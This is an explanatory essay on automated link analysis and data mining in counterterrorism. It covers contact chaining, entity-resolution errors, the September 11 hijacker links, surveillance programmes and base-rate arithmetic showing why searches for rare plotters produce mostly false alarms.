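# Automated link analysis in counterterrorism and its record of false connections

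## What link analysis is and why intelligence agencies turned to it

Link analysis is the practice of finding and mapping connections among people, phone numbers, places and events in data. An analyst or a program draws each person or thing as a point and each recorded contact as a line, then looks at who is closely linked to whom. Investigators used the technique well before 2001, usually to build a case after a crime. Krebs (2002), in *Mapping Networks of Terrorist Cells*, notes its long history in fraud and criminal conspiracy cases. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, intelligence and security agencies wanted to use it for the harder task of finding people who were still planning an attack. They also wanted software to search phone records, travel bookings and other files, which are mostly about people who have nothing to do with terrorism.

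Such a search produces false connections, which are links that the analyst or the program reports as meaningful but that turn out to be wrong or innocent. A small invented network can show how they arise.

### Seeds and hops

Suppose the police have good reason to suspect a man called Victor of planning a bombing. Victor is the seed, the known or suspected person, number or address from which a search starts. His phone exchanged calls last month with two numbers, one belonging to Nora and the other to a pizzeria. A lease also puts him at 12 Mill Street with a housemate, Daniel. On the chart the people, the phones, the pizzeria and the house are points, and the calls and the lease supply the lines. Nora, Daniel and the pizzeria each lie one hop from Victor, a hop being one step of contact. (Investigators count hops from person to person, or from phone number to phone number, so the house that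 joins Victor to Daniel adds no step of its own.)

The search then moves outward. Nora's phone exchanged calls with Leo's, and the pizzeria took orders from forty other customers, so Leo and the forty customers are two hops out. Following communication records hop by hop like this is called contact chaining. Suppose that, of the people found, only Nora and Leo are in the plot. Contact chaining has found them both, but it has also turned up the pizzeria, its forty customers, and Daniel, who has no idea what his housemate is doing. An analyst would rule out the pizzeria immediately. A program would do so only if someone had written a rule for it, and a rule about busy phone numbers would not rule out Daniel.

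Real searches draw on many more kinds of record. Krebs lists bank accounts, emails, court files, payroll and tax records, leases and vehicle registrations among the sources investigators use once they have a suspect. The US National Research Council's *Data Mining and Information Fusion* (2008), an appendix to a longer study of counterterrorism and privacy, treats such searches as ordinary police work made faster and broader, since detectives have always looked into a suspect's money, friends and movements. It cautions that the value of these searches depends entirely on the rules for drawing inferences from the results.

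### When two records may be one person

The chart depends on the Daniel on the lease being the same person as the Daniel in the phone company's files. Deciding whether two records refer to the same person or thing is called entity resolution, and it goes wrong more often than an outsider would guess. The National Research Council gives the reasons. Many databases hold no identification numbers, and some of the numbers they hold are wrong. Some Americans share a Social Security number with a stranger, and others have more than one. People marry, move house and go by nicknames. Clerks misspell names or swap first and last names. Even a name and a birth date together may fit several people.

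A program cannot practically compare every record in a huge file with every other, so it sorts them into blocks, for instance by year of birth, and compares only records in the same block. If one of a man's two records has a wrong digit in the birth year, the program will not compare them.

The Markle Foundation's *Protecting America's Freedom in the Information Age* (2002), the report of a task force of technology executives, former officials and academics, describes software that handles variant spellings of a name. The report itself spells one September 11 hijacker's surname both "Alhamzi" and "Alhazmi" within a few lines. In late 1999 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, knew him only as "Nawaf", alongside a "Khalid" and a "Salem". According to the 9/11 Commission's *Foresight-and Hindsight*, a chapter of its 2004 report, a check of the NSA's own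 database would promptly have suggested the full name Nawaf al Hazmi. A query to the State Department would then have found his US visa, issued in Jeddah on almost the same day as Khalid al Mihdhar's. Nobody asked the NSA to check, and it did not regard researching identities as its job.

### Mistaken identity and innocent contact

Entity resolution can miss a real link by leaving one person's records separate, as happened with Nawaf. It can also create a false link by merging the records of two people, which is mistaken identity. The Markle Foundation's task force gives an example to avoid, in which an analyst puts someone on a watchlist (a government list of known or suspected terrorists used to screen people) for sharing a last name with a known terrorist.

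Innocent contact is a different failure. The records are right and the two people really did speak or share a house, but the contact has nothing to do with terrorism. Daniel and the pizzeria's customers are innocent contacts. The National Research Council mentions someone who becomes a person of interest by misdialling a phone number. It classifies the case as poor data quality, which seems wrong because the record of the call is accurate.

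Anyone trying to reduce errors has to know whether they come from mistaken identity or innocent contact. Better names, birth dates and identity numbers would reduce mistaken identity, and perfect ones would eliminate it, but neither would remove the links created by innocent contact. To clear Daniel, someone has to find out what he and Victor talked about, which the chart does not show.

Krebs used newspaper reports to chart the September 11 hijackers and their direct contacts. He warned against "guilt by association," because knowing a terrorist is a reason to investigate someone but does not prove guilt. Eighteen of the thirty-seven people on his chart were not hijackers, including Lotfi Raissi, an Algerian pilot whom British judges later cleared.

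### Searching without a seed

Every search described so far begins with a suspect. Jonas and Harper (2006), in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining*, call this subject-based analysis. They contrast it with pattern-based search, which scans a whole population for behaviour thought typical of terrorists, without starting from a suspect. Jeff Jonas was then an IBM engineer specialising in identity-matching software, and Jim Harper worked at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

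Card companies search by pattern when they scan every customer's purchases for signs of theft. Jonas and Harper argue that this works because the companies have many thousands of known frauds a year to learn from. Terrorist attacks are few, and each differs from the last. In 2002 the US Transportation Security Administration was nonetheless planning CAPPS II, a system that would reportedly judge, among other things, whether each air passenger was "rooted in the community". The Markle Foundation's task force warned that the system could raise tens of thousands of false alarms, because a search of very many people for very few targets flags mostly the wrong ones.

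The boundary is blurry, and Jonas and Harper themselves call their categories "loose". The task force itself suggested, for example, picking out visa holders from certain countries who had spent more than a month in Afghanistan, then looking for addresses, phone numbers, credit cards or bank accounts they shared with other travellers there. That search doesn't start with a named suspect, but its second half is clearly link analysis.

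### September 11 and "connecting the dots"

Twenty months before the September 11 attacks, American officials already had information about two of the hijackers, according to Jonas and Harper. In January 2000 they learned through covert surveillance that Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar were at a terrorist planning meeting in Kuala Lumpur. In March the CIA learned that al-Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles, but it did not tell the State Department or the FBI. The two men were not added to TIPOFF, the State Department's watchlist, until August 24, 2001. The FBI then assigned the search for al-Mihdhar to one agent, who had never handled a counterterrorism lead, and gave him thirty days to open a case. Al-Hazmi had been listed under his own name in the San Diego telephone directory.

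The Markle Foundation's task force worked through a hypothetical search starting from Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar. It used material from Systems Research & Development, a software firm with CIA-backed venture capital. (Jonas founded the firm, so this account and his own are not independent.) Both men bought seats on American Airlines Flight 77 in late August under their real names, and a check of ticket buyers against the TIPOFF watchlist would have matched them. Shared addresses linked them to Salem al-Hazmi, Mohamed Atta and Marwan al-Shehhi; Atta and al-Shehhi were later aboard the planes that struck the World Trade Center. A shared frequent-flyer number linked al-Mihdhar to Majed Moqed. Atta's phone numbers led to five more men, bringing the total to eleven of the nineteen hijackers. To reach the others, the task force needed a new starting point, Ahmed al-Ghamdi, whose name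 was on an immigration list of expired visas.

Jonas and Harper list more ordinary ties. Abdulaziz al-Omari bought his ticket with Atta's frequent-flyer number, Visa card and address, and gave a phone number that Atta and two other hijackers also used. Nawaf and Salem al-Hazmi booked with one Visa card and one address in Fort Lee, New Jersey. Two of the other hijackers rented the same mailbox in Delray Beach, Florida, for a year. None of them took significant steps to hide who they were.

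Facts like these made "connecting the dots" a goal of government. *How to do it?*, the 9/11 Commission report's chapter on reorganising the intelligence agencies, said this was impossible without analysis that drew on every source, because no one part of the system had all the relevant information.

The hijackers are easy to link now because all nineteen names are known. A search that starts from those names and looks for shared details will only tie one hijacker to another. In August 2001 a search would have started from two names and taken in everyone at each shared address, including landlords and previous tenants, and little in the records would have set Atta apart from the rest. Neither the task force nor Jonas and Harper count the innocent people whom the same steps would have included. The Commission recognized this problem of hindsight and quoted Roberta Wohlstetter, the historian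 of Pearl Harbor, who wrote that after the event a signal "is always crystal clear".

Even once the names were known, it took time to establish how the men were connected. At the end of that September, Goldstein (2001) reported in the Washington Post story *Terror plot was narrow in scope* that the men had worked as a single group, and that the first accounts of four sealed-off cells rested on flawed information from federal investigators. Krebs was still adding a person or a tie almost daily up to six weeks after the attacks, and he had to discard stories about a cell in Detroit that proved false within a week.

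Krebs's finished map also complicates the two-hop account. When he drew only the ties that the hijackers had formed by living and learning together, they were 4.75 steps apart on average, and many men on the same plane were more than two steps apart. Adding six ties from documented meetings reduced the average to 2.79. The task force connected the hijackers in so few steps largely through ticket bookings, and the two men who would have been the starting points made theirs only in late August.

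The Commission doubted that watchlisting the two men would by itself have prevented the attacks, since neither was a pilot and al-Qaeda had adapted when other recruits failed to enter the country. But it thought, as Jonas and Harper stress, that detaining them and following up the leads might have derailed the plot.

A search by pattern did far worse, even with the attackers and their methods already known. In the days after the September 11 attacks, Hank Asher, who owned a data company called Seisint, had its computers look for people in America with traits he thought might suggest ties to terrorism, including ethnicity and religion. By Jonas and Harper's account, he produced a list of the 1,200 people he considered the biggest threats, and five of them were hijackers.

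Jonas and Harper concluded from September 11 that investigators should follow the connections from known suspects to their associates, which required closer attention but no new technology. Others reasoned that terrorists planning an attack must leave traces in the databases that record everyone's calls, purchases and journeys. The National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008) acknowledges that this is not unreasonable. It adds that no program can find the terrorists' traces without searching everyone else's, and that human analysts will inevitably examine some innocent people's data.

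### The programmes

In October 2001 President George W. Bush authorised the President's Surveillance Program, code-named Stellar Wind. Under the program, the NSA intercepted some international calls and emails without court warrants, and collected phone and internet records in bulk so that analysts could trace chains of contacts from suspect numbers.

Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon research programme, became widely known in November 2002, and Congress withdrew its funding in 2003. *Why Data Mining Won't Stop Terror* (Schneier, 2005) describes the idea as gathering as much data as possible about everyone and sifting it for patterns that might indicate a plot. Jonas and Harper find the programme's documents unclear on how far it was meant to go.

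From 2006 the NSA obtained Americans' phone records in bulk through orders of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret. The orders relied on Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed within weeks of the September 11 attacks. Analysts searched the records by contact chaining, starting from approved phone numbers known as seeds.

SKYNET, another NSA programme, became public in 2015 through documents leaked by the former contractor Edward Snowden. It applied machine learning to mobile-phone records from Pakistan to search for people whose movements and calls resembled those of al-Qaeda couriers.

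The Israeli magazine +972 reported in April 2024 that Israel's army had used a system called Lavender in the Gaza war to rate how likely residents were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The army disputes this and describes Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence sources.

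## Why searches for rare people produce mostly false alarms

When an agency searches a country's phone or travel records for terrorists, most of the people it flags will be innocent, even if its test rarely makes a mistake. Terrorists are so rare that even a small error rate among everyone else produces more false alarms than correct matches. This is true of any kind of test and any kind of record.

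### The arithmetic

Three numbers determine a search's precision, which is the share of flagged people who are real targets. The base rate is the share of the searched population who are real targets. The miss rate is the share of real targets the search fails to flag, and the false positive rate is the share of innocent people it flags.

Let b be the base rate, m the miss rate and f the false positive rate. The test correctly flags a share b × (1 − m) of everyone searched and wrongly flags a share (1 − b) × f. So

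precision = b × (1 − m) / [b × (1 − m) + (1 − b) × f]

Suppose that 1,000 people in a country of 300 million are planning attacks, a base rate of 1 in 300,000. A test that catches 99% of the plotters and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag 990 plotters and 2,999,990 other people. Its precision, the share of flagged people who are plotters, would be 990 divided by 3,000,980, or about 0.03%. Investigators would have to check about 3,000 names, on average, to find one plotter.

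People who hear that a test is 99% accurate tend to assume that a flagged person is 99% likely to be guilty. They are confusing the chance that the test flags a plotter with the chance that a flagged person is a plotter, a mistake statisticians call the base rate fallacy.

Catching more plotters hardly raises precision, which in the example is still about 0.03% even if the test misses none. The false positive rate matters far more. For half the names on the list to be plotters, the test could wrongly flag only about one innocent person in 300,000. An agency can usually lower the false positive rate by demanding stronger signs before it flags anyone, but then it misses more plotters.

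The same test does much better when its targets are more common. Jonas and Harper imagine using it to screen all 300 million Americans for a disease that one person in a thousand has. Doctors would find 297,000 of the 300,000 patients but also send nearly three million healthy people for a biopsy. Schneier, in his March 2006 essay *Data Mining for Terrorists*, puts the number of payment cards in circulation in the United States at 900 million, with about 10 million stolen and misused each year. If a card company used the test, about half of its alarms would be correct.

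| Whom or what the search is for | Base rate | Precision with 1% misses and 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| The 19 hijackers of September 11, among 300 million people | 1 in 16 million | 0.0006% |
| 1,000 plotters among 300 million people | 1 in 300,000 | 0.03% |
| Patients with the disease in Jonas and Harper's example | 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| Stolen cards, on Schneier's figures | 1 in 90 | 53% |
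| Supporters of impeaching President Bush in a 2006 poll | 3 in 10 | 98% |

The last row adapts a calculation by Floyd Rudmin, a psychologist at the University of Tromsø. In *The Politics of Paranoia and Intimidation* (2006), he argued that the NSA's monitoring of phone calls and emails could not find terrorists but would be very good at finding the president's opponents, because there were so many of them.

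Rudmin also assumed that there were 1,000 terrorists among 300 million people. He assumed the NSA had a false positive rate of 0.01%, one hundredth of the 1% in the example. If the agency caught 40% of the terrorists, 1.3% of the people it flagged would be terrorists, and if it caught 70%, 2.3% would be. He then tried a test that caught 90% and wrongly flagged only one innocent person in 100,000, which raised the share to 23%. He called the system useless in every case.

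That claim goes too far. Rudmin reasoned that a precision of 50% would be no better than flipping a coin, but flipping a coin for every American would produce a list of 150 million people with one terrorist in every 300,000 names. When Schneier (2006) reposted the calculation with approval in *Terrorists, Data Mining, and the Base Rate Fallacy*, his readers spotted the error within minutes. A list on which 23 of every 100 names belonged to terrorists would be a great success. Rudmin's figures do establish how good a test has to be to produce such a list, but he offered no evidence that any real test came close.

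His essay also points out that nobody knows the true base rate, so an alarmed agency can overestimate it and trust a bad list. If its analysts believe there are a million terrorists in the country, the formula gives them a precision of 99% for the same test, and they will trust the names it produces. If there are really 100, about 97% of the people they flag will be innocent.

Schneier's essay counted events instead of people. He assumed a trillion emails, calls, purchases and other events a year, ten of which were terrorists plotting, and a test with a 1% false positive rate. The test would raise 27 million false alarms a day, or a billion for every real plot. Cutting the false positive rate to one in a million would still leave 2,750 a day. These totals exaggerate the work, since one person's unusual week could set off dozens of alarms that an investigator would clear together. Schneier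 also compared stolen cards with events, even though each card is used for many transactions, as one of his readers complained. Counting people, as Rudmin did, is fairer, but plotters are still thousands of times rarer than stolen cards.

### Testing the same people again

In a 2007 GCN interview, *Privacy, efficiency on the agenda*, the technology-policy researcher Kim Taipale said that cross-checking the results of several independent models would quickly weed out false positives.

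The arithmetic supports him as long as the models are independent. Suppose the three million flagged people in the example take another test of the same quality, whose mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. It keeps 980 of the 990 plotters and wrongly flags 1% of the innocent people, or about 30,000. Precision is now about 3%. One more such test leaves 970 plotters and 300 innocent people, which raises precision to 76%. The three tests together miss 30 plotters, while the first test alone missed ten.

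Suppose the tests' mistakes are not quite independent, and any test of this kind would flag one in a hundred of the three million innocent people whom the first test flags. One of them might be an aid worker who flies to Peshawar several times a year, wires money there and takes calls from there at night. Because of her job, checks of her travel, bank account and phone would all flag her. No number of further tests of this kind would remove the 30,000 people like her.

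| Tests passed | Plotters left | Innocent people left, independent mistakes | Precision | Innocent people left, 1 in 100 always flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 990 | 3,000,000 | 0.03% | 3,000,000 | 0.03% |
| 2 | 980 | 30,000 | 3% | 60,000 | 1.6% |
| 3 | 970 | 300 | 76% | 30,300 | 3% |

A small overlap in the tests' mistakes therefore removes nearly all the benefit of the third test. If the tests always make the same mistakes, repeating them adds nothing.

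Real tests are likely to share mistakes because they draw on the same records. The National Research Council points out that when a program wrongly merges two people's files, a cluster of false information attaches to one of them. Every later test that reads the merged file will start from the same error. The Council's appendix on data mining discusses combining different kinds of evidence, such as a money transfer from one country to another, unusual purchases of explosives and a rise in air travel between the two countries. To estimate the probability of an attack from these, an analyst has to assume how they depend on one another. The Council thought any such assumption would be extremely difficult to check because attacks are so rare.

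### Too few attacks to learn from

So far the example has assumed that the agency has a test that catches 99% of plotters. If Jonas and Harper are right that attacks are too few and too varied to learn from, nobody could build such a test.

The National Research Council made the same argument in more detail. A program that learns to tell two kinds of things apart needs many labelled examples of both. Airport baggage scanners can have these examples because passengers constantly pack forbidden items, often by accident, and an inspector who opens the bag finds out whether the machine was right. Lenders have long records of people who repaid their loans and people who did not. No-fly lists have nothing comparable, since very few people have ever tried to attack an aircraft, and those who try may use aliases and forged passports. The Council knew of no data set that reliably labelled both terrorists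 and other people.

Developers could get more examples to train the program on, but each method has a drawback. They could count people with looser links to terrorism as targets, but the program would then learn to flag more innocent people. They could have police and intelligence officers label tens of thousands of real files, though hardly any would concern a terrorist. They could also add invented terrorists to real data. With the last two methods, the program learns what the officers already think a terrorist looks like, and it can't learn to recognize a kind of plot they have not imagined.

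An agency without examples can still search for behaviour that is merely unusual. Jonas and Harper call this offensive to a free country, where everyone ought to be an outlier in some way, and say terrorists could defeat it by behaving as normally as possible. The Council objects on statistical grounds that ordinary people do unusual things all the time, such as visiting new places, withdrawing more cash than ever before and phoning people they've never phoned. The more kinds of behaviour a program considers together, the more people look unusual. If 1% of people are unusual in any one respect, and the respects are unrelated, about 18% will be unusual in at least one of twenty.

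The shortage of known terrorists also makes it hard to measure how well a search works. An agency can estimate its precision by investigating a sample of the people it flags, which is expensive but possible. To estimate the miss rate, it would have to investigate people it did not flag. In the example, the ten plotters the test misses are among 297 million people, so investigators would have to investigate about 30 million of them to find one. The Council recommended checking some unflagged people but admitted that the chance of discovering a miss was remote.

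A month after Jonas and Harper's paper came out, Taipale (2007) answered it in *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs*, his testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee. He argued that instead of learning from attacks, a program can learn from the more common things plotters do beforehand, such as stealing identities, moving money, setting up front businesses, acquiring weapons and attending training camps. Analysts can also draw on jihadist manuals and websites, and on "red teams" of specialists who plan imaginary attacks using what is known of real ones. If terrorists change their behaviour to escape detection, the change may reveal them. British forces in Northern Ireland, for example, used to watch the side roads near a roadblock for drivers trying to avoid it.

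Identity theft is common enough to train a program on, which is a good reply to the complaint that there is nothing to learn from. The program might become very good at spotting identity theft, but nearly all the thieves it finds will be ordinary criminals. If each of the 1,000 plotters used one stolen card, 9,999 of every 10,000 stolen cards would still have nothing to do with terrorism. Taipale's solution was to combine several such signs. This is reasonable, since few innocent people will have a false identity, a front company and a stock of weapons, but few plotters may have all three either. If half of the plotters show each sign, and the signs are unrelated, only one plotter in eight shows all three.

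### Ranking, cheap checks and the cost of a miss

Several people accept the arithmetic but deny that it makes such searches pointless. SmartData Collective's *Data Mining and Terrorism… Counterpoint* (2010), a blog post by a data-mining practitioner, agrees with Schneier that no program could reliably identify previously unknown terrorists. But it points out that most such programs produce a probability for each person, which their owners use to decide whom to look at first, as marketers do with mailing lists.

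Taipale made the same point with the marketing term "lift", the factor by which a selected group does better than the population at large. Jonas and Harper had imagined a shop that used its data to pick out likely customers and got replies from only a few in a hundred, which they counted as a false positive rate above 90%. Taipale objected that a 5% reply rate is a success if writing to everyone would have brought 2.5%, because the shop has halved its marketing costs. In counterterrorism, he said, any appreciable lift means a better use of limited resources.

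He was right about the shop, but finding terrorists requires a much higher lift. The test in the worked example has a lift of 99, far above anything in his marketing example, yet its list contains one plotter in 3,000 names. A list with one plotter in ten names would need a lift of 30,000. Ranking people instead of flagging them doesn't avoid this problem. As the National Research Council noted, somebody still has to decide how far down the list to go. The formula then applies to everyone above that cutoff. Ranking helps only if the people at the very top are tens of thousands of times likelier than average to be plotters, which is hard to establish without known plotters to test it on.

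The program's usefulness also depends on what the agency's staff would otherwise be doing. Any lift is better than choosing people at random, but no agency does that. Staff already have tips, captured phones and known suspects to pursue, and Jonas and Harper objected that checking the program's names would take time from those leads.

The most practical reply is that the first search only has to narrow the list of people to investigate. One of Schneier's readers sketched how this might work, using Rudmin's figure of 30,000 false positives. If these arrived over a year, thirty reviewers could each check four or five a day and cut the list to about 3,000. A closer review with more data, including wiretaps, would leave 300 or 400 people, perhaps fifty of them terrorists, which is a number the police could manage.

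The reader admitted that he was making up the numbers, and his result depends heavily on Rudmin's 0.01% false positive rate. At 1%, each of the thirty reviewers would face about 400 names a day. The reviews also drop many of the terrorists. The search had caught 400 of Rudmin's 1,000, the reader's first review kept about 100 of them, and the second kept fifty. The police would end up with a very good list, and those fifty would be well worth catching, but the list would leave out 95% of the terrorists.

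Filtering in stages does solve the false-alarm problem when each check draws on new information. A reviewer can clear the aid worker by learning why she flies to Peshawar, but not by looking at her phone records again. Doctors do the same when they follow a cheap screening test with a more exact one, as another of Schneier's readers remarked. But somebody has to carry out the later checks, and they intrude on the people being checked. The Council observed that further investigation "necessarily results" in an examination of private personal information, and can deprive people of some of their freedom. In the example, three million innocent people would be investigated this way at the second stage.

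Ted Senator, a data-mining researcher at the defence contractor SAIC, argued that critics neglect this later stage. In *On the Efficacy of Data Mining for Security Applications*, a 2009 conference paper, he wrote that a match to a pattern usually leads to a closer look by a human analyst, and that agencies rarely if ever take serious action on the match alone. This safeguard depends on the analyst's attention, and an analyst who has cleared 2,999 names in a row might be no more careful with the next one. The Council worried that a young or inexperienced analyst could all too easily play safe by accepting whatever the computer had concluded, a tendency that psychologists call automation bias.

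Others point to the harm of missing a terrorist. A reader of Schneier's blog who understood decision theory pointed out that precision alone cannot show whether a search is worthwhile, because that also depends on how much harm comes from suspecting an innocent person and from missing a terrorist. A check is worth making if the precision multiplied by the value of finding a plotter exceeds the cost of the check. At a precision of one in 3,000, finding a plotter has to be worth more than the cost of 3,000 checks. If a quick look at a file costs $100, each plotter costs about $300,000 to find, which a government would readily pay after September 11. If each name needs a proper investigation costing $10,000, the price is $30 million a plotter and $30 billion for the whole list.

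This argument changes only how low a precision people will accept, not the precision itself. It also assumes that the agency can check as many names as it wants. If its staff could check only 30,000 names a year, and worked through the three million on the list in no particular order, they would find about ten of the 990 plotters in a year. The more harm a missed plotter could do, the more important it is that staff don't spend their time on the wrong names.

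### Starting from a seed

Of the proposed answers to this problem, searching fewer people improves the odds most. A plotter's friends are much more likely to be plotters than strangers are, so an agency that starts from a known suspect begins with a far higher base rate. Defenders and critics of automated searches largely agree on this. Taipale's best example was a frequent-flyer number shared with a known terrorist, Senator thought that starting from people already known to be risky was often the most effective method, and the National Research Council considered close association with a suspect a strong predictor. Jonas and Harper recommended starting from known suspects. Even Schneier wanted people to investigate suspected plots and direct the computers, and objected to computers directing the people.

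The advantage fades quickly as the search moves outward. If everyone has 75 contacts and no two people share any, a seed leads to 75 numbers at the first hop, 5,625 at the second and 421,875 at the third. Suppose the seed belongs to a plot with twenty other members, five at the first hop, ten at the second and five at the third. At each hop, the agency applies the same test as before, which misses 1% of plotters and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else.

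| Hop | Numbers reached | Plotters among them | Base rate | Precision after the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | 5 | 1 in 15 | 88% |
| 2 | 5,625 | 10 | 1 in 563 | 15% |
| 3 | 421,875 | 5 | 1 in 84,375 | 0.1% |

The test is excellent at the first hop and still useful at the second. At the third, it flags more than 4,000 innocent people along with the five plotters, and the agency loses nearly all the benefit of starting from a suspect.

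In real networks, friends tend to know each other, so the same phone numbers turn up repeatedly and the totals are smaller. Busy numbers can make the totals much larger. A single pizzeria with 10,000 customers, one hop from the seed, would add more people at the second hop than all the other contacts together.

An agency can limit false alarms by stopping one or two hops from the seed, but then it will miss anyone further out. The September 11 hijackers were more than four steps apart on average in Krebs's chart of their closest ties. A seed also doesn't help find a plotter who has no contact with any known suspect, and if the agency has chosen the wrong person as its seed, the people around him are no more likely to be plotters than anyone else. Starting from a seed therefore helps with the rarity of plotters only among people close to the seed, and it makes the agency dependent on whoever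 supplies the seed.

### The National Research Council's verdict

The Department of Homeland Security, which might have used such programs, helped sponsor the committee that wrote the Council's 2008 study. Nextgov's *Data tools outstrip laws, policies* (2008) reported that the government did not review the study before publication. The committee concluded that automatically identifying terrorists by data mining, or by any other known method, was "neither feasible as an objective nor desirable as a goal" of technology development. It said that without a clear idea of what a threatening pattern looks like, a search would produce more false leads than any reasonable number of investigators could handle.

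The committee still saw some uses for the software. It thought that searches for patterns associated with earlier attacks might uncover similar plots, and that forcing terrorists to invent new methods would itself be useful. Software could also take over routine work, such as detecting aliases or gathering everything known about one suspect. Even a program that was bad at recognising terrorists might save analysts time if it was good at recognising harmless behaviour. The committee expected data mining to help most against medium-sized attacks, such as truck bombs. A lone gunman needs little preparation and leaves few traces, while a group capable of a nuclear attack would take great care to hide its traces, although such a complicated plan might also give it more chances to make mistakes.

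It recommended using data mining results to decide where to direct scarce investigators, with the firm limit that no one should face arrest, a search or the loss of a right because of those results alone.

The committee also proposed a framework for judging programs before an agency deploys them and at intervals afterwards. The criteria are whether a program works and whether it is lawful and consistent with American values. A program does not count as working just because it is better than nothing, or because it prevents attacks regardless of the consequences. Grounding every aircraft, for example, would stop bombs on planes but would not meet this standard.

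To show that a program works, its sponsors should state a clear purpose and test it in stages, from simulations and laboratory trials to small and then larger field trials. They should run it on historical data and have people attack it as terrorists might. No agency or vendor should do all the testing of its own product. The criteria for law and values include a senior official's written certification, annual independent audits and regular reports to Congress.

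The framework requires a false positive rate that is acceptable given the purpose of the search, what happens to the people it flags and how likely they are to be investigated further. It also requires a procedure for counting mistakes, reporting them to the developers and putting things right for the people affected. The committee set no numerical limit, which is sensible, since a rate that is tolerable for a second look at a file would be too high for a no-fly list. But without a limit, the agency that wants the program has a good deal of room to decide what is acceptable.

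The committee said that the government had received much of the same advice before and had largely failed to follow it. It found "little evidence of any effective evaluation" of the programs then in use to detect terrorists by automated analysis of databases.

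## How link-detection methods performed in tests

The calculations so far used assumed error rates. Researchers have also tried to measure how well link-detection methods work, in tests on invented populations and on real records. The Pentagon paid for much of the work on invented populations, and the NSA ran a test on the records of 55 million phones in Pakistan.

### DARPA's invented terrorists

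DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was seeking better link analysis before the September 11 attacks. Its call for proposals, *Evidence Extraction and Link Discovery (EELD) Program* (2001), is dated February 23, 2001. After the attacks, DARPA moved the work into the office that ran Total Information Awareness. It budgeted about $45 million for link discovery between 2002 and 2005, according to its *Report to Congress regarding the Terrorism Information Awareness Program* (2003). The software was meant to extract relationships from intelligence messages and news reports, join them into patterns, and learn new patterns from examples.

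Ted Senator, who later defended data mining in his 2009 paper, managed the programme. In *Evidence Extraction and Link Discovery Program*, a 2002 speech, he said that fraud detection looks for outliers, but the most dangerous terrorists would take care to look normal. He wanted to find "in-liers", people whose acts are ordinary individually and suspicious only in combination. His examples were getting a pilot's licence, paying cash for a last-minute air ticket and overstaying a visa. He said that searching everyone's transactions for groups of linked people would not work, because it could not show whether a group was doing anything wrong. His programme would start from people already named in police and intelligence reports and work outward.

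That made the programme depend on how well software could read the reports. Senator hoped it would extract relationships with 90% to 95% accuracy, which the best software then achieved for names. Even at 90%, a chain of three extracted links would be entirely correct only 73% of the time, if the errors were independent.

Real records contained too few known terrorists to measure such errors, so the testers invented populations. Schrag and Goldfedder (2006), in *Expressive Threat Detection Validation Framework*, describe a laboratory that their company, IET, built for an Air Force link-discovery programme called EAGLE. Software simulated people and groups, some of them hostile, and recorded what they did. It then hid part of the record, corrupted some of the rest and passed what remained as evidence to a detection program, which tried to identify the hostile people. A scoring program compared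 the results with the truth.

Invented data also raised few problems of privacy or secrecy, so university researchers could work on it. The testers could change more than 100 settings to see what made a plot harder to find. A world of 100,000 people and a million recorded transactions took about 12 minutes to generate, and one ten times as large took about four hours.

The testers made hostile people rarer over the years. The first year's worlds had about 1,000 people each, with four hostile people for every ten others. The fourth-year plan called for a million people and a ratio of about one to 1,250. That is a much harder problem, but hostile people would still be 240 times as common as in the earlier example of 1,000 plotters among 300 million people.

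### Scoring people by their neighbours

Jensen, Rattigan and Blau (2003), three computer scientists at the University of Massachusetts funded by DARPA's programme, used a much simpler invented population to test the argument about false alarms. *Information Awareness* was a response to critics of Total Information Awareness, including the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society for computer scientists. The ACM had told the Senate that even a system that wrongly flagged only 0.1% of records could misidentify as many as three million Americans a year if it checked everyone monthly. Jensen and his co-authors replied that a person wrongly flagged in January would probably be flagged again in February, so the annual total counted the same people up to ten times.

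Jensen and colleagues objected mainly to the critics' assumption that an automated link-analysis system would judge each person separately, give a yes or no, and do so only once. They thought a realistic system would use the links between people, give everyone a score, and revise the scores in a second round.

One test used a simulated population of 5,000 people in 1,000 groups of five, the size of most of the September 11 hijacking teams. Each group had a 2% chance of being hostile, and every member of a hostile group was hostile, so about 100 people were hostile. Each person had four links. On average, half of the links led to members of the same group, and the rest led to outsiders chosen at random. The program had data on the links but not on who belonged to which group.

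In the first round the program gave each person a score that depended partly on chance. Scores averaged 0 for innocent people and 1.5 for hostile people, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, so many innocent people scored higher than many hostile ones. In the second round the program replaced each person's score with the average of their score and those of everyone linked to them. This usually lowered an innocent person's unluckily high score, because their neighbours had low ones, and it raised a hostile person's low score, because they had hostile neighbours.

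The second round did better than the first at every cutoff. The researchers published the comparison as curves, but their settings allow a rough estimate of the gain. With the cutoff set to catch half of the hostile people, the first round would flag about 7% of the innocent people and the second about 3%. Both lists would include about 50 hostile people, but the number of innocent people would fall from about 330 to about 150, raising precision from 13% to 25%.

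This is a real improvement, and it counters the claim that a system has to judge people one at a time, but it does not resolve the problem that terrorists are rare. One person in 50 was hostile in the simulation, while the researchers noted that even extremely high estimates put terrorists at fewer than one in 10,000 Americans. If the second round wrongly flagged 3% of 300 million people, it would produce nine million false alarms while catching 500 of 1,000 plotters. The researchers judged their method by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a hostile person picked at random outscores an innocent one. That measure doesn't depend on how rare hostile people are, so it shows how well a method ranks people but not how many false alarms it will produce.

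The tests included 100 trials at each of many settings. The method worked better when a larger share of links stayed within groups, when the initial scores were more accurate, and when groups were larger. Averaging added little when most links went outside the group.

Critics had also said that such a system would need one enormous database about everybody. The researchers tried starting the program with only basic information on all 5,000 people. It then collected links only for the 2% with the highest scores, and next for the people linked to them. It ended up with complete records on only about 10% of the population and did somewhat worse than with full access. In the United States, 10% would be 30 million people, and the program would still need basic information on everyone else.

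### What the invented plotters lacked

Jensen and colleagues called their model "extremely simple" and listed the conditions it depended on. Plotters had to have links to other plotters, so the second round would barely help find a lone attacker. Those links also had to appear in the records, but a real plotter can stop phoning the others, use a false identity, or make many meaningless calls to hide the few that matter.

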